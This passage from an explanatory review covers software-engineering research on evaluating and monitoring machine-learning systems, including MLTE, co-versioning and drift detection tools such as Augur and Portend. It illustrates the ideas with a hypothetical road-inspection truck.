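Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated MLTE when they published their 2023 paper. A year later, Brower-Sinning and colleagues reported on its use by several teams in one organisation, which builds mostly computer-vision and prediction models for use in the field. Many of the organisation's models had been failing during integration, testing or operation. Developers and product owners said MLTE made data scientists think beyond accuracy, produced more relevant requirements and caught problems before production. Brower-Sinning and colleagues do not report failure rates from before or after the teams began using MLTE, or how many people gave feedback.

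The organisation is unnamed. Lewis's slides from the same year report "very positive feedback and results" at the Army's AI centre, but the centre helped to create MLTE, so this feedback is not independent. Lewis also planned a more informative measurement, the time between the government deciding that a system is ready and the system passing all its operational tests. A fall in that time would show that the extra work at the start is worthwhile. The 2026 paper does not report this measurement.

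That paper concerns the list of qualities that teams should consider in the negotiation. International standards mix properties of a whole system with properties of its parts. For example, they include "co-existence", which means that a product can share a computer with other products without harming them. A model developer cannot test this alone. Lewis and colleagues started with 163 attributes from three standards and two earlier studies, merged duplicates, and kept those that developers can test on an ML component. This left 30 attributes in seven categories. They have built the list into MLTE.

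They then surveyed 22 practitioners. When asked what they tested or should test, respondents mentioned accuracy far more often than anything else, in about 19% of all answers. More than half had at most read about quality attributes. All 22 agreed or strongly agreed that considering such attributes finds more problems before production. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because respondents were agreeing with a favourable statement and the survey did not count problems. A user study of the list within MLTE is still to come.

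MLTE is under active development. Version 2.0 followed the announcement in May 2025. PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages, dates version 2.5.0 to February 2026 and also lists a later release, *mlte 2.7.0*. Public use looks modest. An undated ecosyste.ms page, *mlte-python*, shows 885 downloads in a month and one other code repository that depends on the package. The page tracks MLTE under an older package name, so its figures miss anyone who installed it under the current one. Downloads are also a poor count of users because automated systems make many of them.

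## How should a system be designed and monitored once a model is in use?

A team can use MLTE to show that a model meets its requirements before it goes into service. After that, the surrounding software largely determines whether anyone notices when the model stops meeting them. For example, it matters whether the system keeps its input. Lewis, Ozkaya and Xu addressed such design decisions in *Software Architecture Challenges for ML Systems* (2021).

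### Architecture and monitorability

*Overcoming Software Architecture Challenges for ML-Enabled Systems* (Ozkaya, 2021) uses a standard textbook's definition of software architecture as the set of structures people need to reason about a system, which comprise its components, the relations among them, and the properties of both. On the road-inspection truck, the architecture has one program convert the pictures before another labels them, and nothing stores the pictures afterwards. The architecture makes some quality attributes possible and rules out others. Without stored pictures, operators cannot check last week's labels, however good their monitoring tool is.

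In a 2023 talk, summarised in Lewis, Muccini and colleagues' *Software Architecture and Machine Learning*, Lewis argued that an ML component is still a software component, but its behaviour depends on data, so its results can get worse even if the code doesn't change. Lewis therefore wants monitorability to be a "driving" quality attribute, one that shapes the design from the start. Ozkaya's slides say that designers should decide which components will detect a decline in the model and which will collect users' feedback on the right answers. Designers may also have to adjust the system's existing monitoring.

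Monitorability was less prominent in an earlier version of the argument. In *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems*, Pons and Ozkaya (2019) chose five attributes for the public sector: data centricity (treating data as a main concern of the design), privacy, security, explainability and sustainability. They mentioned monitoring only as advice under data centricity. The mismatch interviews, which produced many complaints about runtime metrics, took place between the two sets of slides and may have influenced the change.

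Like the 2019 mismatch paper, both sets of slides warn that software, data and models change at different rates. Pons and Ozkaya advise teams to plan for data changes that force a model update outside the normal release schedule. They also suggest that locking approved algorithms and updating cautiously would help early deployments succeed. These recommendations are in tension because a locked model is easier to approve but goes out of date.

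### One retraining, step by step

Suppose the army unit finally sends the data scientist its ten thousand pictures of snowy roads. The data scientist retrains the smaller model, which labels a picture in 1.5 seconds. Cracks are hard to see in snow, so the data scientist also enlarges the input from 224 by 224 pixels to 320 by 320. Accuracy on winter pictures improves.

The new input has about twice as many pixels. If labelling time grows in proportion, each picture now takes three seconds, but the camera still takes one every two seconds. The truck's conversion code also still produces the old size. Ozkaya's remedy is **co-architecting**, which means that teams should develop the architecture of the pipeline that produces the model together with the architecture of the system that uses it. If the engineer had helped choose the picture size, they might have settled on 256 by 256, which would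 take just under two seconds.

The team makes that change and installs the new model. Another program on the truck sends a repair crew to any stretch of road with a damage score above 0.8. The new model tends to give higher scores, so the crew gets twice as many call-outs, although nobody has changed the program that sends them. Ozkaya cites a principle from an earlier paper by Sculley and colleagues, "changing anything changes everything", and recommends keeping routine changes separate from data changes that affect many other parts of the system.

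In April the model starts reporting wet tarmac as damage, and the team wants to restore the autumn model. If the engineer restores only the model file, the old model will receive pictures of the wrong size. **Co-versioning** is meant to prevent this. In Ozkaya's version, a team can trace a deployed model back through its test results and evaluation data to its parameters and training data. The truck's team would also need to record which conversion code and score limit belong with each model. Ozkaya also recommends decoupling model changes from the rest of the system, which is compatible with co-versioning because a team can install a model separately and still record what it works with.

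This care is still needed when retraining is automatic. A Software Engineering Institute blog post warns that current automated pipelines retrain quickly but only refit the old model to new data, without analysing what has changed. If an overnight update to the camera had reversed the colours, the right fix would be to correct the conversion code, because retraining on the reversed pictures would hide the fault until the next update.

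### How much of this is new?

Lewis, Ozkaya and others organised a seminar on these questions in July 2023 at Dagstuhl, a computer science meeting centre in Germany. One participant, Anastas Stoyanovsky of Amazon, held that machine learning "has not changed anything fundamental about architectural thinking or methods". Stoyanovsky thought that only the combination of quality attributes was new and that the remaining work was mostly practical execution.

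Lena Pons of the SEI argued that conventional practice covers some of the important quality attributes but that others need new patterns and tactics. (A tactic is a single design decision that improves one quality attribute, and a pattern combines several tactics.) Justus Bogner of the University of Stuttgart asked whether existing diagrams and documentation could describe these systems adequately, and a working group called for a separate architectural view of the data. Bradley Schmerl's team at Carnegie Mellon was applying established methods for self-adapting software to ML components. The team had run into several problems, such as observations that arrive too late, but found that the existing concepts seemed to apply.

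The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the organisers also wrote that the fundamentals of architecture practice do not change. The remaining dispute is whether architects can meet the new priorities with designs they already know. In the truck example, software architects know how to store pictures and record versions, but they are probably less used to choosing which pictures to store so that a later check gives a fair estimate of accuracy. The talks were statements of position, so they could not settle the dispute.

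Serban and Visser (2021), in *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges*, offer more systematic evidence from outside the SEI. They drew 18 challenges from 42 articles, added two from interviews with 10 practitioners, and then surveyed 48 software architects. The interviewees' views could support both sides at Dagstuhl. They thought the need for continuous retraining had the greatest effect on architecture, but they also gave a high rating to tight coupling between components, a problem architects knew long before machine learning.

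The study gives some support to co-versioning. Only one interviewee raised the difficulty of tracing a decision back to a particular model and its data, but 77% of the survey respondents had some strategy for it. They chose mainly from a list of solutions that the researchers supplied, which may have raised the figure. The study recorded what architects did but did not assess whether it worked.

The architects had different priorities from Pons and Ozkaya, ranking scalability and hardware among their leading concerns and privacy and security very low. The two findings may be compatible, because Pons and Ozkaya were writing about the public sector and only 9% of the respondents worked for government organisations.

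Serban and Visser also found that teams that tested their models tended to test their data, but these tests were not significantly associated with ordinary software tests. They conclude that machine-learning and software-engineering concerns remain separate, which is relevant to mismatch. With 48 respondents, the survey could easily have missed a moderate association.

### Four things to monitor

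Ozkaya advises designers to work out separately how they will monitor the quality of the data, the model, the software and the service. The slides do not say what each kind of monitoring would miss, but the truck provides examples:

| What to monitor | A check on the truck | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Picture size, brightness, mix of road types | A new rule about what counts as damage |
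| Model | Accuracy on a weekly sample that someone has labelled | A sudden fall between samples, or errors on a rare kind of road |
| Software | Crashes, error messages, memory use | Wrong labels that cause no error |
| Service | Seconds per picture, hours out of action | Wrong labels that arrive on time |

The operators in the original example had only the last two. If they had added only the weekly sample, they would have known that the model was doing badly in November, but not why. A brightness check might have pointed to the snow, but it would not have shown whether the snow affected the model's performance.

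Serban and Visser also list silent failure among their challenges. They report that, besides alerts, some teams use several versions of a model, whose disagreements can reveal a problem. Comparing versions requires no labels, but two models trained on summer pictures may agree and both be wrong about snow.

### Why drift is not the same as lost accuracy

Drift is a change over time that makes production data differ from training data, or that alters the relation the model learned. Suppose the truck's model is right about 94% of main roads, 90% of town streets and 85% of dirt tracks. With the training shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, its overall accuracy is 91%. A fleet of trucks then collects one million pictures, with shares of 50.2%, 29.9% and 19.9%. The chi-square check gives 8.0 + 3.3 + 5.0 = 16.3, well above the alarm level of 5.99. These small differences set off the alarm because there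 are so many pictures. If the model is as good as before on each type of road, its overall accuracy has risen slightly, from 91.00% to 91.01%.

The check can also miss a drop in accuracy. When snow falls, accuracy may drop to 70% while the mix of road types stays the same. A check on brightness might catch that, but no check on the pictures would catch a change in the army's rules. If cracks now count as damage from 10 centimetres instead of 30, the pictures and the model's answers stay the same, but more of the answers are wrong. Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* explains why nobody can truly detect such a change without labels. Seldon's *Drift Detection* suggests proxies, such as watching for a change in the model's predictions. That can help when the proportion of damaged roads changes, but not when the rules change, because the same pictures still produce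 the same predictions.

*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) tracked sales forecasts on three data sets during March 2022 and found that the input data drifted but the size of the forecasting errors hardly changed. *Matchmaker*, by Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues, studied two models in use at a large cloud provider and found drops in accuracy of up to 40%, even though the provider retrained the models frequently.

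The alternative, measuring accuracy directly, requires labels. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022) uses the term "feedback loop length" for the time between serving a prediction and getting feedback on it. A website that recommends products may get feedback within minutes, because the customer clicks or doesn't. The army might wait weeks for a repair crew to inspect a stretch that the model reported. Nobody visits the stretches that it passed as sound, so the damage it missed may never get a label. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) points out that measuring performance again in production is not feasible when labels are late or unavailable.

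### Augur and Portend

In *Augur* (2022), Lewis and colleagues proposed a way to make drift alarms more informative. During development the team has labels, so it can create drift artificially and see how it affects the model. The team then uses the results to decide what to monitor once the model is in use and there are no labels.

Lewis's project on predicting the decline of deployed models addressed a weakness in the common practice of retraining at fixed intervals. According to the project's entry in the SEI's *Research Review 2021*, an interval chosen without analysis may be too long, so that people act on bad results. If it is too short, retraining wastes bandwidth, which may be scarce in the field, and each installation risks errors that put the system out of action. Lewis and colleagues add that not every organisation has the data and resources to retrain regularly.

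Applied to the truck, with invented numbers, the procedure might go as follows. The team mixes increasing shares of snow pictures into its test set. For each mixture it records the accuracy, along with measurements that it could also take in service without labels:

| Snow pictures | Accuracy | Average brightness (0 to 255) | Share of dirt tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.0% | 110 | 20% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 116 | 20% |
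| 20% | 86.8% | 122 | 20% |
| 30% | 84.7% | 128 | 20% |
| 40% | 82.6% | 134 | 20% |

Brightness rises as accuracy falls, so it is a useful metric for this kind of drift, while the share of dirt tracks is useless. If the unit needs at least 85% accuracy, the team sets the alarm at a brightness of about 127. The team then builds the check into the truck's monitoring, and Augur includes software libraries for this.

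Common monitoring tools can set thresholds without such an analysis. According to *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024), NannyML can set its limits a number of standard deviations from the average of the training data, three by default. Evidently AI lets users adjust both the threshold and the proportion of variables that must drift before an alarm. If average brightness normally varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 4, a limit of three standard deviations would raise the alarm at 122, when the model is still good enough. With a standard deviation of 10, the alarm would come at 140, when accuracy has already fallen to 80.5%.

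The researchers planned to experiment with neural networks that detect objects in images, using a public set of satellite pictures as test data. They limited the project to data drift and intended to vary its frequency, recurrence and abruptness. Lewis and colleagues describe the resulting toolset and experiments as an "initial demonstration". That is a fair description of what such experiments can establish, because the researchers choose the drift themselves.

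Portend followed in 2025. The Software Engineering Institute's catalogue of blog posts, *artificial intelligence engineering*, describes it as an open-source toolset that simulates data drift and identifies the right metrics for detecting drift in production. Portend looks like Augur's successor, because its purpose is similar and three of the six people who introduced it (Lewis, Pons and Sebastián Echeverría) had worked on the 2021 project. The catalogue's short description does not mention Augur, however.

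### When real drift differs from the simulation

The main weakness of this approach is that the team has to guess how the world will change. On the truck, a brightness alarm tuned to snow might go off on a sunny day in July and miss a road covered in dark mud. The developers also have to know that the truck drives in winter to simulate snow, so simulation still depends on the kind of information that causes mismatch when it isn't shared.

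In *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, Gerostathopoulos, Lago and colleagues (2024) propose that a team collect what experts know about events that cause drift and make it available to the staff on call. Portend's users could also use a list of such events to decide what to simulate. Unforeseen events require other methods, such as those in the Software Engineering Institute's *Out of Distribution Detection*, which aim to recognise input that a model was not trained to handle. In one of its examples, a military system mistakes civilian vehicles for targets once it is deployed in snowy mountains. These methods can also raise false alarms, because unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong answer.

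Mallick and colleagues found that accuracy in the two deployments varied a great deal as well as falling, whereas in the truck's simulation it declines in neat steps. A threshold that works on a regular decline may work less well on an erratic one.

A convincing test would set thresholds from simulated drift, apply them to past records from a working system, and compare the alarms with labels that arrived later. Such a test could use the supply-chain data and the cloud provider's models. Well-chosen thresholds should raise few or no alarms on the supply-chain data, where the forecasts stayed about as accurate as before, and should raise alarms for the cloud provider's models before the large drops.

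### Systems built on generative models

The SEI has published less about monitoring generative models, which produce text or images instead of choosing from fixed labels. Its blog catalogue from mid-2025 includes posts on evaluating language models, covering text summarisation, accuracy, calibration and robustness, but the SEI does not seem to have released a counterpart to Portend for generative systems in use. At Dagstuhl, Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, suggested "radical observability" and the design of guardrails for systems built on large general-purpose models, but only as initial directions.

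Suppose the army adds a language model that writes a repair report from the truck's labels. Operators can measure crashes and response times as before. Accuracy is harder to measure, because many different reports could be correct and someone has to decide whether a missing detail matters. If an outside supplier runs the model, it may replace the model on its own schedule. The army would then need to keep a set of past cases with reports that its engineers have approved, and rerun the cases whenever the version changes.
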